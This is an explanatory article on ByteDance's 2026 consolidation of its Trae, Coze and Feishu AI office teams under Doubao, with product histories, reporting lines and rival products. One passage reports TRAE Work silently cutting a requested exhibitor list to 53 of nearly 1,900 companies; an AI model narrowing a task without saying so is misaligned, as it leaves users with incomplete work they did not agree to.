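# ByteDance's move of the Trae and Coze teams into Doubao, August 2026

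## ByteDance's overlapping AI products before August 2026

In August 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese internet company behind the video apps Douyin and TikTok, moved its Trae and Coze teams into the group that runs Doubao, its AI assistant. Trae was a family of programming tools, and Coze was a platform for building AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out the steps of a task. The three products were quite different at first, but by the middle of 2026 an office worker could use any of them, or ByteDance's workplace software Feishu, to research a subject and write it up.

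Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded ByteDance in Beijing in 2012. Its first success was Toutiao, a news app that selects stories for each reader, and Douyin followed in 2016. Liang has run the company since 2021.

Doubao, the most widely used AI app in China, answers questions, searches the web and drafts text in a chat window. It had 382.3 million monthly users in June 2026, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile in Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen had 167.2 million, DeepSeek 130 million, Tencent's Yuanbao 49.8 million and Ant Group's Afu 29 million, so Doubao had slightly more than the other four combined. It had reached 100 million daily users around the end of 2025, according to KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*. ByteDance also uses the name Doubao for its language models. Trae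 and Coze run on those models too, so a product could use a Doubao model without having any connection to the Doubao app or the people who made it.

Feishu, called Lark internationally, combines a company's chat, documents and meetings. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud computing business, rents companies computing power and access to the Doubao models. It charges for the models by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Zhang (2025), in the technology outlet TMTPost, reported that one of the faster models cost 0.15 yuan per million tokens read and 1.5 yuan per million written. Feishu and Volcano Engine both sell to companies, whereas Doubao built its user base among individuals. In July 2026 ByteDance divided Feishu's staff between Volcano Engine and Doubao.

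### Editors, workflows and agents

An integrated development environment (IDE) is a program for writing software. It combines a code editor with tools for running code and finding bugs. An AI IDE adds a language model that completes lines as the developer types, explains other people's code, suggests fixes and writes new code from a description in ordinary language. The developer can still open and edit every file by hand.

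Low-code workflows and agents both let people automate a job without writing a program, but they differ in who decides what happens next. To produce a daily news briefing on the chip industry with a low-code workflow, for example, someone lays out the steps beforehand as boxes on a canvas and connects them with lines. At eight each morning, the workflow fetches the newest articles from five listed websites, has a language model shorten each one to two sentences, pastes the results into a template and posts the briefing to a group chat. The model writes the summaries but has no influence on anything else. If one of the sites moves to a new address, the briefing fails or goes out with a gap until the person who drew the workflow repairs that box.

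An agent receives only a goal, such as a briefing on the chip industry every morning. The model picks a first action, perhaps a web search, and software carries it out. The model then uses the results to pick another action, and this repeats until the model treats the job as finished. It may open six articles, find that four repeat one company's announcement, and search for the original. The order of steps may differ the next day because no person fixed it. An agent therefore suits jobs whose steps are hard to foresee. It is also harder to check, since the user sees the result and perhaps a log of actions but never approved the steps beforehand.

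In practice, a workflow can include an agent as one of its steps, and an agent can run a workflow as one of its tools. The terms are also used loosely. In *AI素养训练营*, a beginners' course on the Jiangnan University library's website, Tu Shengda (屠盛达) defines an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts on them. Tu then recommends Coze to people with no technical background because they can assemble an agent visually. If the person assembling the parts also fixes their order, the result is closer to a workflow, even if the platform calls it an agent.

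### Trae, from code editor to office tool

Trae's predecessor was MarsCode, a coding assistant that ByteDance released in 2024 and marketed in China as Doubao MarsCode. ByteDance's coding line therefore carried the Doubao name two years before the company put it under Doubao's management. According to Shen Xiaofei's (申小飞, 2026) report on Shi Yang's departure, *字节TRAE原负责人石扬离职*, Shi joined ByteDance in 2024 and appeared at public events first for the company's open-source committee, then as product head of Doubao MarsCode, and later as head of Trae.

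ByteDance released Trae internationally in January 2025 and in China on 3 March. The editions differed mainly in their models. Developers abroad could use OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their makers don't offer in China. The Chinese edition came with Doubao-1.5-pro and let users switch to two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to TMTPost's *ByteDance Launches Trae Domestic Version as "Smart Collaborative AI IDE"* (2025). This edition also introduced Builder Mode, which went beyond completing lines of code and produced whole applications from plain-language descriptions.

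In May 2025, ByteDance's security department told employees that it would begin phasing out outside coding tools on 30 June, including the American editors Cursor and Windsurf, and replace them with Trae. TMTPost's *ByteDance to Ban Third-Party AI Coding Tools, Promotes In-House Trae IDE* (2025) reports that the department made the change because it feared data leaks. ByteDance also began selling subscriptions to Trae's international edition in May.

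Trae became a full agent on 21 July 2025, when SOLO mode launched. Until then, the AI had advised developers while they wrote the code. According to DoNews' *实测新版TRAE* (2026), a developer using SOLO mode states a task, and the AI works out what the project needs, decides the order of the steps, writes the code, calls other tools, runs the program and inspects the result. The developer checks the work at the end.

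According to Trae's annual report, which ByteDance published on 26 December 2025, the product had more than 6 million registered users worldwide, and more than 1.6 million, roughly a quarter, were active in a month. DoNews reported that about 6,000 people, or one registered user in a thousand, wrote code with Trae on more than 200 days of the year. These numbers are respectable for a professional tool in its first year but tiny beside Doubao's. QuestMobile's June 2026 count for Doubao is well over 200 times Trae's monthly figure. The two counts come from different sources and are half a year apart, but those differences are too small to explain the gap.

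The step into office work followed from SOLO mode. DoNews argues that an AI system that takes over a whole development task has to do more than write code, since the task also includes settling the requirements and writing the documentation. An agent that can do those things for a programmer can also do them for people who never program. In 2026 ByteDance split this side of the product into a separate application, TRAE SOLO, which it renamed TRAE Work in June. Developers kept TRAE IDE, the code editor, and TRAE CLI, a command-line version.

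### Coze, from chatbots to teams of agents

Coze approached the same place from the opposite side, since its first users were people who could not program. The usual chronology, set out by Yunyingpai (运营派, 2026), in *字节AI开发平台“扣子”企业版下架 大厂AI产品接连调整*, begins in December 2023, when ByteDance opened Coze overseas as a place to make chatbots without code. The Chinese service, Kouzi, followed in February 2024. (An account of Coze in KrASIA's *ByteDance launches Coze, its new AI agent platform, in beta* has ByteDance introducing it in mid-2023, which may refer to an earlier stage than the public opening.)

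By early 2024 people had made thousands of chatbots, for purposes from looking things up to emotional support. The chatbots created interest in the idea, but most had trouble finding users and even more trouble keeping them. According to KrASIA, which adapted a feature from the Chinese business publication LatePost, the Coze team concluded that applications doing one particular job within a person's existing work grew faster and kept users better than general chatbots. The team, which had more than two million applications on the platform to compare, turned towards work tasks.

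The result was Coze Space, which entered beta testing on 18 April 2025. Within hours, demand exceeded the computing power ByteDance had set aside for it. Its general agent, which one member of the Coze team compared to "an inexperienced intern", had two modes. In exploration mode, the agent acted on a request immediately. In planning mode, it first wrote out its steps, asked the user to approve them and kept asking for input as it worked, which restored some of the control that a workflow gives. LatePost's testers found planning mode better for complicated tasks.

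LatePost asked Coze Space for American tariff rates on a list of goods that included T-shirts, bibles, sneakers, antibiotics and vitamin C supplements. The agent consulted government sources and got two rates right, but the others were out of date. OpenAI's Deep Research did slightly better on the same question but also left gaps. Coze Space's first specialist agents were one for user research and one for Chinese shares that the Coze team developed with the brokerage Huatai Securities. The share agent took about 40 minutes to analyse how tariffs would affect the battery maker CATL. Most of its findings were accurate, but a few were made up.

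Coze Space already drew on other ByteDance products. It ran mainly on Doubao 1.5 Pro, which the team chose after comparing six Chinese models. The team had considered DeepSeek-R1 but found it weak at operating other software. TechNode's *TikTok's owner ByteDance launches internal beta for Coze Space* (2025) notes that it could connect to Lark and the map service Amap through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and outside software that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The Coze team integrated Feishu more deeply, turning its documents, spreadsheets and databases into tools that an agent could operate. With a user's permission, the agent could read a company file and write its answer into another one. KrASIA considered this kind of access Coze's main advantage, reasoning that good models were becoming available to everyone but private working data was not.

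In July 2025 ByteDance published the source code for Coze's core. TMTPost's *ByteDance Open-Sources AI Agent Development Platform “Coze”* (2025) lists two parts, Coze Studio for building agents and Coze Loop for testing and running them, both released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Zhang describes the release as part of Volcano Engine's plan to attract outside developers to its agent tools. Companies could now run Coze Studio on their own machines without paying ByteDance for the platform, though they would still need access to a model.

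In December 2025, ByteDance moved Coze into programming by turning the original development platform into Coze Programming (扣子编程), where an AI writes complete applications in code and the canvas of boxes is no longer central. A few months later, TRAE SOLO extended Trae into office work, so each product now covered the area where the other had started.

ByteDance released two more versions of Coze in 2026. Coze 2.5, in April, introduced Agent World, which ByteDance presented as a way for agents to run for long periods without supervision. Coze 3.0 made agents work in groups. Yunyingpai dates its release to May, while other accounts give 1 June. TMTPost's *实测扣子3.0*, a review published on 10 June, calls the version recently released, which fits late May or early June better than early May.

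### The same report from four products

In the summer of 2026, ByteDance offered at least four AI products that a marketing employee could use to prepare for a trade fair by finding out what is new this year, writing a short report, listing the exhibitors worth visiting and making slides for a meeting. One of them, Aily, is Feishu's own agent service, which companies use to set up assistants that work from their Feishu documents and chats.

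| Product | How the job begins | What the product adds |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | The user asks in the chat window and refines the answer by asking again | An assistant that a very large number of people already use |
| Aily | The user asks an assistant inside Feishu | Background from the company's own documents and conversations |
| TRAE Work | The user states the goal, and one agent searches, reads and produces files | Access to folders on the user's computer; finished reports, slides and spreadsheets |
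| Coze 3.0 | The user opens a project and addresses a main agent, which divides up the job | Several people and several agents working in one shared space |

A writer for the technology outlet Leikeji gave TRAE Work almost exactly this assignment before the IFA electronics fair in Berlin, and described the outcome in Sina's *杂活全丢给AI做，TRAE Work这体验也太赞了* (2026). TRAE Work consulted 45 web pages and in under four minutes delivered a report with 15 suggested article topics. Asked for a list of all the exhibitors, it made a spreadsheet of 53 companies sorted into four priority levels, although the fair's own directory had nearly 1,900. The writer was content with the shorter list, but TRAE Work had narrowed the request on its own, and a user who needed the full directory would have had to notice the omission.

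An earlier task in the same review shows the loop of action and result, and where it needed a person. The writer wanted a table of everything Leikeji had published from an AI conference in July. TRAE Work found 18 items. When the writer said that was too few, it found that the web page loaded more entries on scrolling, switched to operating a browser, and returned all 38. It then turned these into a 14-page slide deck, which the writer judged useful in places but not ready to show at a meeting. The review is enthusiastic, as its title makes plain. It compares TRAE Work with no other product, so it is good evidence of what the software could do but not of whether Doubao or Coze would have done it as well.

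TMTPost gave Coze 3.0 a similar assignment, asking it to plan a new social media account about AI, starting with a survey of successful accounts. The main agent split the request into three stages and gave each to a different agent. The first output was a report on four platforms and four kinds of account. It covered how each kind earns money and how much competition it faces, and recommended reviewing AI tools on the video sites Bilibili and Douyin. All the people and agents in a project see the same background material and the same record of who has done what.

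Users can add an agent to such a project by connecting one that already runs on their own computer, including other companies' agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They can also create a new one in the cloud or choose a ready-made one for an occupation such as research analyst. The reviewer cared most about the first option. People who used Claude Code to plan software and Codex to write it had been copying text between them by hand, and Coze 3.0 let them use both in the same project.

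Doubao was also moving towards company work. By 30 July ByteDance was testing an enterprise edition with some Feishu customers, which could use a company's Feishu documents, spreadsheets, meetings and group chats within its permissions. The trial, which DoNews mentions briefly, is relevant here because access to that material had set Aily apart from an ordinary chatbot. The Coze team had built its own way to access much of the same material a year earlier.

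The four products were still not interchangeable. A programmer with a large project had reason to stay in TRAE IDE, and someone coordinating several agents had reason to prefer Coze. For the trade fair, though, the products differed mainly in where the user started and which files they could access. A new customer would have had to learn all four to find out which one to use.

### Internal competition

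ByteDance had long let several teams build similar products at once. Management would then put money and staff behind the most popular one and merge the others or let them fade. The Chinese press calls this horse racing. Short video is the classic case. In 2016 the company launched Douyin, Huoshan and the service later named Xigua Video, and by 2020 Douyin was so far ahead that Huoshan became an edition of it.

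Building overlapping products makes sense when nobody knows what form a product should take. In 2023 it was not obvious whether people would want one assistant for everything, thousands of small chatbots, or AI inside the software they already had. A company that tries all three learns from its users which they prefer, but it duplicates work, because each team needs its own way to make slides, handle payments and reach a customer's files.

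The office products of 2026 fit the pattern only in part. Three short-video teams competed for the same viewers more or less from the start, but the office teams began with different customers. Trae served programmers, Coze served people who wanted a chatbot but could not write one, and Feishu sold to companies. Their products began to overlap later, when models became good enough to complete whole tasks and a team that had built an agent for one kind of work could extend it to related work with little extra effort. Much of the overlap therefore seems to have been unplanned, although it left users with the same surplus of choices as planned competition.

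ByteDance's structure did little to stop the drift. Trae belonged to the engineering architecture department, according to Shen. That was a more natural place for a programming tool than for an office product. Coze had its own team, also outside the Doubao group, and Zhang counts the platform among Volcano Engine's offerings. Feishu had its own product managers. Each team could justify its next feature by pointing to its own users' requests, and only somebody senior to them all could have decided that one team should give way to another.

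## What changed in July and August 2026

ByteDance brought these teams together in two steps. On 30 July 2026, it divided Feishu between Doubao and Volcano Engine. On 24 August, the press reported that the Trae and Coze teams would also join Doubao. The next morning, ByteDance launched Doubao Work, a separate office agent under the Doubao brand. ByteDance announced the July change itself, but it confirmed only part of the change reported in August.

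### The division of Feishu

Feishu had been one of ByteDance's six main business units, alongside Douyin, TikTok, Volcano Engine, the education business Dali and the games business Nuverse. Each unit's head reported directly to Liang Rubo, according to Caixin. Feishu had its own staff for everything from designing a feature to selling it.

On 30 July ByteDance dissolved the unit. Feishu's product team joined Doubao's in a new organisation under Zhao Qi, who runs Doubao. Chen and Lv (2026) reported in *China’s ByteDance, Alibaba Merge AI Office Tools in Push to Commercialize AI* that Xie Xin, the head of Feishu, would answer to Zhao.

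Feishu's marketing, sales and customer-service staff went to Volcano Engine instead. They and Volcano Engine's own sales staff formed the Creativity Service Platform (创造力服务平台), led by Volcano Engine's head, Tan Dai. According to TechNode's *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026), the platform handles both access to AI models and finished software such as Feishu, so one sales team can offer a company both. Caixin reports that ByteDance put the annualised revenue of its language-model business at $4 billion, based on average consumption in July. ByteDance said this was more than all other Chinese model developers earned together, but did not name the developers it had counted.

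Customers saw little change. ByteDance kept the Feishu brand and said that its existing products and services would stay the same. Feishu's developers now shared a manager with Doubao's developers, while the people who sold Feishu and dealt with its customers had a different one. A large customer's request for a new feature would have to pass from Tan's organisation to Zhao's, whereas one executive had previously been responsible for both sales and development.

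For at least one product, the reorganisation formalised an existing collaboration between the Feishu and Doubao teams. TechNode cites sources who said Feishu's team had played a major part in developing the Doubao Enterprise Edition, which was already on trial.

On 14 August ByteDance renamed Feishu's assistant from Aily智能伙伴 (roughly "Aily smart companion") to 豆包工作伙伴 ("Doubao work companion"). Feishu users thus had an assistant with Doubao's name eleven days before Doubao Work came out. The change fitted the hope Liang had expressed to employees on 6 August that Doubao would become a "backbone business", one large enough to pull related businesses along with it.

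### The reports of 24 August

The fullest account of the Trae and Coze move came from Intelligent Emergence (智能涌现), a technology publication that belongs to the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技, 2026), in *字节跳动整合AI办公产品*, relayed it the same afternoon. Both teams were to move whole. TRAE Work and Coze would be combined with Doubao's functions for office work, while TRAE IDE and TRAE CLI would continue as the Doubao brand's programming line. The product and operations staff would all report to Zhao Qi. (In Chinese internet companies, operations staff are the people who promote a product and look after its users.)

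This plan kept the Trae team together but treated its products differently. The code editor and the command-line tool had no equivalent in Doubao, so they could continue much as before under a new parent brand. TRAE Work had an equivalent, or would have one the next day. "Combined" could mean anything from closing TRAE Work and moving its users to Doubao to keeping both applications on shared underlying software. The wording was just as open for Coze. Huxiu's *赛马之后，字节收兵* (2026), a commentary by Shi Can (石灿), describes combining the "relevant capabilities" of TRAE Work and Coze with Doubao. That suggests reusing parts of the products, but it doesn't establish whether either would remain a separate application.

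According to Guan Cong's report for Caixin, *AI办公应用大战正酣* (2026), Trae and Coze had both been in the product development and engineering architecture department (产品研发和工程架构部). Sharing a department had evidently not stopped the two teams from building similar things. Whether a shared boss in the Doubao group would do more to prevent this overlap depended on how closely that boss managed them, which the reports did not cover.

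The reporting lines changed as follows over the two steps:

| Team | Before 30 July | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao product team | Zhao Qi | Zhao Qi |
| Feishu product team | Xie Xin, who reported to Liang Rubo | Xie Xin, who reports to Zhao Qi |
| Feishu marketing, sales and customer service | Feishu, under Xie Xin | Creativity Service Platform, under Tan Dai |
| Trae product and operations staff | Product development and engineering architecture department | Zhao Qi |
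| Coze product and operations staff | Product development and engineering architecture department | Zhao Qi |

Zhao thus became responsible for all four products that an office worker could have used to prepare for the trade fair. The table's last two rows are based on Intelligent Emergence's account, which said the entire teams were moving but gave a reporting line only for product and operations staff. It is unclear whether the engineers would also report to Zhao, or to a technical manager elsewhere.

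### What the sources and the company confirmed

Bloomberg also reported that ByteDance was folding the teams behind Trae and Coze into Doubao. eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work* (2026), a summary that draws on Bloomberg and Caixin, credits Bloomberg for this. The summary also covers the separate plans for TRAE Work, Coze and the programming tools, but does not credit those details to Bloomberg. They match what Intelligent Emergence had published.

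Jing Daily's *ByteDance folds AI tools Into Doubao super-app to fight Tencent* cites "people familiar with the private plans" for its account of the reorganisation. These people were probably Bloomberg's sources, because the article gives the same figure as Bloomberg for Tencent's rival office agent WorkBuddy, 21 million monthly visits in June. If so, Bloomberg was reporting a plan that the company had not yet made public and that could still change.

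*ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*, an article by Lv Qian in the business news outlet Yicai, provides some further support. Lv writes that Yicai had learned of the full integration of both teams into Doubao. Lv doesn't credit 36Kr or Bloomberg, which suggests Yicai did its own reporting, but the article adds no details that would prove it.

ByteDance replied to the reports on 24 August, confirming that a reorganisation was taking place. It said the change was meant to coordinate product and technical resources better and improve users' experience of AI at work, and that existing users' rights would be unaffected. Guan, Phoenix Technology and the business magazine Caijing, in *字节跳动发布“豆包工作”，大厂AI办公竞争加剧* (2026), all carry essentially the same reply. It did not cover Zhao's new responsibilities or the plans for individual products, so those details depend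 on the press reports.

The promise to users was also narrower than the English reports suggest. Caixin's English edition reported that ByteDance would preserve existing users' "rights and services", and eWeek repeated the phrase. The Chinese reports mention only 权益, a word that usually refers to what a customer is entitled to, such as the remaining months of a paid subscription. ByteDance could honour those entitlements and still rename a product, or close it and move its subscribers elsewhere. In July it had explicitly promised to leave Feishu's products and services unchanged, but the Chinese version of its August reply contains no comparable promise about Trae or Coze.

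ByteDance did not disclose how many people were moving or what budgets they would have. These numbers would have helped show whether it was adding two working teams to Doubao or mainly looking for savings. It also gave no timetable for combining the products and did not say who would sell Trae and Coze to companies, although in July it had carefully separated Feishu's salespeople from Feishu's developers.

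Trae and Coze also had users abroad, where ByteDance's main assistant is a separate app called Dola. According to Caixin, the company had named Doubao and Dola as its two main priorities for 2026. It did not explain whether the overseas versions of Trae and Coze would be attached to Dola, take on the Doubao name or stay as they were.

### Doubao Work

Doubao Work came out on the morning of 25 August, less than a day after the reports about Trae and Coze, so it is unlikely to have resulted from the merger, although people from the two teams may have contributed earlier. It developed more directly from the Doubao app. On 22 August, ITHome's *消息称字节豆包最快下周发布对标腾讯WorkBuddy产品* (2026) relayed a report from a Yicai publication that ByteDance would turn the app's "work task" mode into a separate application to compete with WorkBuddy. Doubao's website already had a "new work task" button next to the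 new chat button.

ByteDance had been adding to this mode quickly. In the week or so before the launch, it let users control their computer from a phone and gave the agent a virtual Windows desktop (one that exists only in software) where it can open and click through programs. ByteDance also added a side panel for work in progress and access to a cloud computer, a machine in a data centre that users operate over the internet. Phoenix Technology counted more than 200 skills and connectors. Skills are reusable sets of instructions for one type of task, and connectors link the agent to other software.

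The finished product is an agent for long office tasks. According to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Doubao Work with Feishu integration and 30-day free access* (2026), it handles documents, spreadsheets and presentations. With the user's permission, it can also operate a browser or a virtual desktop. This lets it use the menus and buttons of older or unusual programs that have no connector, as a person would, although this takes more steps than a direct connection and leaves more room for error.

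#### How it uses Feishu data

ByteDance presented the connection to Feishu as the main difference between Doubao Work and other agents. Signing in with a Feishu account gives the agent access to company knowledge that the account can already open. According to Caijing, the agent can use chat histories, documents, meeting notes and calendars, as far as the user has authorised. Inside Feishu, ByteDance turned the entry point for the Doubao Enterprise Edition into one for Doubao Work, so the July trial led directly into the August product.

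The company's settings determine what an employee may see, and the employee's authorisation determines how much of that the agent may use. Suppose a sales manager asks for a briefing before a customer meeting. Doubao Work could find the meeting in the calendar, read the notes from the previous one, search the group chat for promises colleagues have made since, and put the results into a document. The agent has no access to the finance team's folder if the manager has none, and it should still leave the folder alone if the manager can open it but has not authorised the agent to use documents.

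This arrangement means a company doesn't have to write separate access rules for the agent, but any mistakes in the existing rules carry over. A salary list accidentally shared with the whole company may go unnoticed for years because nobody looks for it, but an agent that searches everything its user can open is much more likely to find it. iTiger's *ByteDance Enters the Corporate Office Agent Arena* lists further protections, including separation of personal and company data, encryption, and a log of operations that administrators can audit. The log can help a company discover such an accident, but only after the agent has read the file.

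#### Price and resemblance to Trae and Coze

People who downloaded the desktop program or updated the app received 30 days of free subscription access. eWeek noted on the day of the launch that ByteDance had not announced a price for the period after that. Companies therefore could not yet work out what adopting the agent would cost.

ByteDance's other products could already do much of what Doubao Work offered. TRAE Work could operate a browser and produce spreadsheets and slides, and Coze's agent could use Feishu documents. Doubao Work's clearest advantages over them were the Doubao brand and a deeper connection to Feishu, which came more from ByteDance's organisation than from any new ability of the agent. Nothing like Trae's code editor or Coze's workflow canvas appears in the launch reports.

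For the time being, the launch added one more overlapping product. Guan described Doubao Work as unifying ByteDance's office agents under one product and brand, but TRAE Work and Coze were both still available on 25 August.

#### Features added since the launch

Doubao Work became more like the other products over the autumn. In September, ByteDance added a goal mode and a plan mode to it. Coze Space had launched with a planning mode the year before.

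By 12 November, Doubao Work also offered models from three other Chinese developers, according to a headline in Yicai's daily news round-up *AI进化速递* (2026). These were Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.AI's GLM and DeepSeek. Trae's Chinese edition had long offered DeepSeek's models, and Alibaba had added GLM and DeepSeek models to its own office agent on 14 August, before Doubao Work existed. The company was thus willing to include competitors' models in a product that shares the Doubao name with ByteDance's own models.

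On 3 December TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026) reported that ByteDance had formally opened AI coworkers, a feature that lets a company create agents for its employees to share. An ordinary office agent works for one person at a time, so two colleagues who need the same weekly report may each have to explain the task. A shared agent could let them set it up once. The feature moved Doubao Work towards the shared projects that had made Coze 3.0 distinctive.

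## Why ByteDance concentrated its products: the case for

ByteDance said very little about why it moved the Trae and Coze teams. Its reply to reporters on 24 August mentioned only better coordination and a better user experience. Liang Rubo said more on 6 August and 15 September, but both times he was talking about the July division of Feishu, and the published accounts of his speeches do not mention Trae or Coze. Reporters and analysts inferred much of the case for the August move.

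### What Liang told employees

At a companywide meeting on 6 August, Liang named AI, information platforms and transaction services as ByteDance's three core businesses. He said the three were closely connected and that he hoped Doubao would become a backbone business, according to Li Yutong (李宇彤, 2026) in the National Business Daily report *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会*. ByteDance had earlier talked about narrowing its range of businesses. Phoenix Technology reports that Liang now explained this as giving priority to backbone businesses, citing how Douyin had helped online shopping and local services.

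A shop that sells through Douyin can reach people who came to watch videos, without persuading them to install another app. Doubao could give office tools the same access to its users. Someone who already asks Doubao about recipes might give it a spreadsheet to tidy, later pay for longer jobs, and eventually ask an employer to buy it. TRAE Work and Coze had to find their own users, so by this reasoning both had a lot to gain from joining Doubao.

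Liang also said ByteDance acted in the summer of 2026 because AI for productive work had developed faster than it expected and business customers had become more important. His main evidence, as Yicai reported it, was that more than nine in ten new Feishu customers were also buying Feishu's AI products. That figure covers only new customers and leaves out how much they spent. A company choosing workplace software in 2026 may well add an AI package if it costs little. The figure also describes AI inside Feishu, so it is stronger evidence for connecting Doubao to Feishu than for moving Trae or Coze.

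ByteDance's lag in language models may also have been a reason for the move. Liang said in the speech that these models had fallen further behind the leading foreign ones, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026), although the Doubao app remained competitive and the company's video model, Seedance, was at the frontier. ByteDance would keep developing its own models and accept being behind for a while. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, had recently ruled out catching up by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. A company with a weaker model has to compete on other things, such as its number of users and its access to their files, and it can combine those more easily if one group controls them. Liang doesn't seem to have made this connection, but it would strengthen his case.

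### What he told customers in September

Liang returned to the subject at a Feishu conference on 15 September. He said that agents had become usable at the end of 2025. They have to work with people, their working environment and other agents, he said, and their abilities depend on the underlying model. He concluded that agents, models and the collaborative workplace had to be closely joined.

Wu Li (吴丽, 2026) reports in *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：豆包、飞书与火山引擎整合后 将加大企业市场投入* that, under CEO Liang Rubo's division of the work, Doubao Work supplies the intelligence and Feishu holds a company's background information and tools. Volcano Engine supplies models, computing power and development tools to companies that want their own agents, which can also work in Feishu.

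Suppose an agent keeps misreading a certain kind of Feishu table. The model team could train on more such tables, the agent team could add a check before the agent writes anything, or the Feishu team could simplify how the table is presented. If the three teams answer to different executives, each can wait for the others to act. A manager responsible for both the agent and Feishu can at least compare those two teams' fixes and order the one that takes less work.

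The argument fits Doubao and Feishu well, and it extends easily to TRAE Work, which needs the same access to people's files. Coze fits less easily because it lets people build agents, and in Liang's scheme the tools for that come from Volcano Engine, although ByteDance had reportedly put Coze in the Doubao group three weeks earlier. Liang was also speaking to customers, six weeks after the reorganisation he was explaining, so his account may be tidier than the original reasoning. Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* leads with his promise to those customers that ByteDance would devote more resources to them.

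### Duplicated work

Wallstreetcn's *抢夺企业Agent入口！腾讯、阿里、字节新一轮大战一触即发*, an analysis published on the day of the Feishu announcement, says ByteDance's product lines are more scattered than Tencent's or Alibaba's. If the Trae, Coze, Doubao and Feishu teams each build their own agent tools, they duplicate more work as agents take on more kinds of tasks. One group could build the tools once and free the others for different work.

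Maintenance makes the waste worse. If three teams each keep their own connectors to the same 100 outside programs, ByteDance has 300 connectors to look after. Whenever one of those programs changes, three programmers make the same repair. Wallstreetcn adds that parallel teams poach each other's staff.

The best evidence that ByteDance itself thought this way comes from a Feishu insider, who told Chen and Lv that the July reorganisation was meant to reduce duplicated effort and waste. The insider was talking about Feishu. On the August move, Intelligent Emergence reported that productivity agents had been Doubao's most important strategic direction since the start of the year, and that Doubao would reuse the experience Trae and Coze had built up. That would save work, but nobody has published how many people were doing the same job in different teams, so the size of the saving is unknown.

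The argument also has a gap, because teams can share software without sharing a boss. ByteDance's teams already did, since Trae, Coze and Feishu all ran on Doubao models. Internal competition may explain why they didn't share more. A team that expects to lose its budget if another team's agent does better has little reason to adopt that team's tools or hand over its own. A common manager can end the competition and order the teams to share. That is a good reason to combine the teams, but it doesn't require ByteDance to sell everything under one name.

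Huxiu's *办公级Agent三国杀一触即发* (2026) suggests that ByteDance may also have wanted records of office work to train its models. Language models have learned mostly from internet text and conversations, which rarely record how someone breaks down a job, corrects a draft and delivers the result. An office agent's records cover the whole process and could help train a better agent. They would be especially valuable to a company that had ruled out distillation, and a single product would collect them in a single format. This motive remains speculative, and the benefit would be limited because many companies would refuse to let a supplier train on their internal work.

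### Tencent and Alibaba

A team of about ten people in Tencent's cloud business developed WorkBuddy. Tencent launched it in March 2026 as a workbench for anyone with a desk job rather than as a second programming assistant. Monthly visits from personal computers rose from about 8 million just after the launch to 20.97 million in June, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews. Wallstreetcn reports that use grew fastest among people in human resources, administration, operations and finance, and among production-line engineers. The June ranking by the research firm Analysys put Trae second with 12.79 million visits and Alibaba's QoderWork third with 7.88 million.

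Alibaba had three office agents: QoderWork from its cloud business, Wukong from its workplace platform DingTalk, and MuleRun from a start-up team. In late July it merged them into one product, Qwen Office, with QoderWork as the technical base and DingTalk in charge. Earlier that month, Tencent had moved the team behind its QClaw agent in with the WorkBuddy team.

The market leader was growing quickly, and both of ByteDance's main rivals had begun to pool their staff. If ByteDance kept four separate teams, it would have fewer people on each product than a rival with one team, and no obvious product to advertise. It therefore made sense to combine the teams under its best-known AI brand.

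The June ranking supports this less firmly than many reports implied. It counts visits, so one person who opens a product every morning is counted many times. WorkBuddy's widely reported lead over second and third place combined was only 300,000 visits. Huang Qingchun (黄青春, 2026), in *字节AI战略，变了*, identifies the Trae entry as the Chinese edition of TRAE IDE, so Analysys seems to have ranked a code editor alongside office agents. Trae was still ByteDance's highest-ranked entry, and its team was one of those that lost their separate place in the company.

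Tencent's success also complicates the case for concentration. A small team built WorkBuddy as one of several agents Tencent was developing at once. Tencent backed WorkBuddy heavily as its leading product, but after the July change it still had the desktop agent Marvis and was testing another agent inside WeCom, its workplace chat app.

Figures from the autumn are better for ByteDance. WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users in early November and Doubao Work had more than eight million, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*. Doubao Work had been out for less than three months, so Doubao seems to have brought users to an office product quickly, as expected. It is unclear how much the Trae and Coze teams contributed, because ByteDance had built the first version before they arrived. The bank Citi had put WorkBuddy's daily users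 above 13 million in July, which is hard to reconcile with Tencent's own lower figure four months later unless the two counted differently.

### Who would pay

Doubao's popularity was expensive because every question to a language model uses computing power, whereas an app funded by advertising costs little more to run when another person joins. Yicai argues that this expense ended the old strategy of buying an audience first and earning money from it later. Around the Chinese New Year in February 2026, Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan to promote Yuanbao, and Alibaba put 3 billion yuan into a campaign for Qwen. Doubao became the exclusive AI partner of the holiday gala on state television, and its daily users reached 145 million. The new users of all three apps stopped using them soon after the promotions ended.

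ByteDance began charging for a professional edition of Doubao on 24 June, at 68, 200 or 500 yuan a month (about $10, $30 or $74). Its main attraction was a mode for office tasks, according to Huang. By the end of July, Wallstreetcn, citing LatePost, had reported that Doubao earned less than 1 million yuan a day, in a year when ByteDance expected to spend about 200 billion yuan on AI infrastructure. If all that income had come from the cheapest plan, Doubao would have had at most about 440,000 subscribers, little more than 0.1% of its monthly users.

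Commentators inferred from numbers like these that consumers were resisting subscriptions and that ByteDance therefore needed companies to pay. The claim about consumers is plausible but not established, because the professional edition was only five weeks old and LatePost's figure may date from before its launch. Low revenue could also have more than one cause, since some people may have objected to the price and others may have found the free version good enough.

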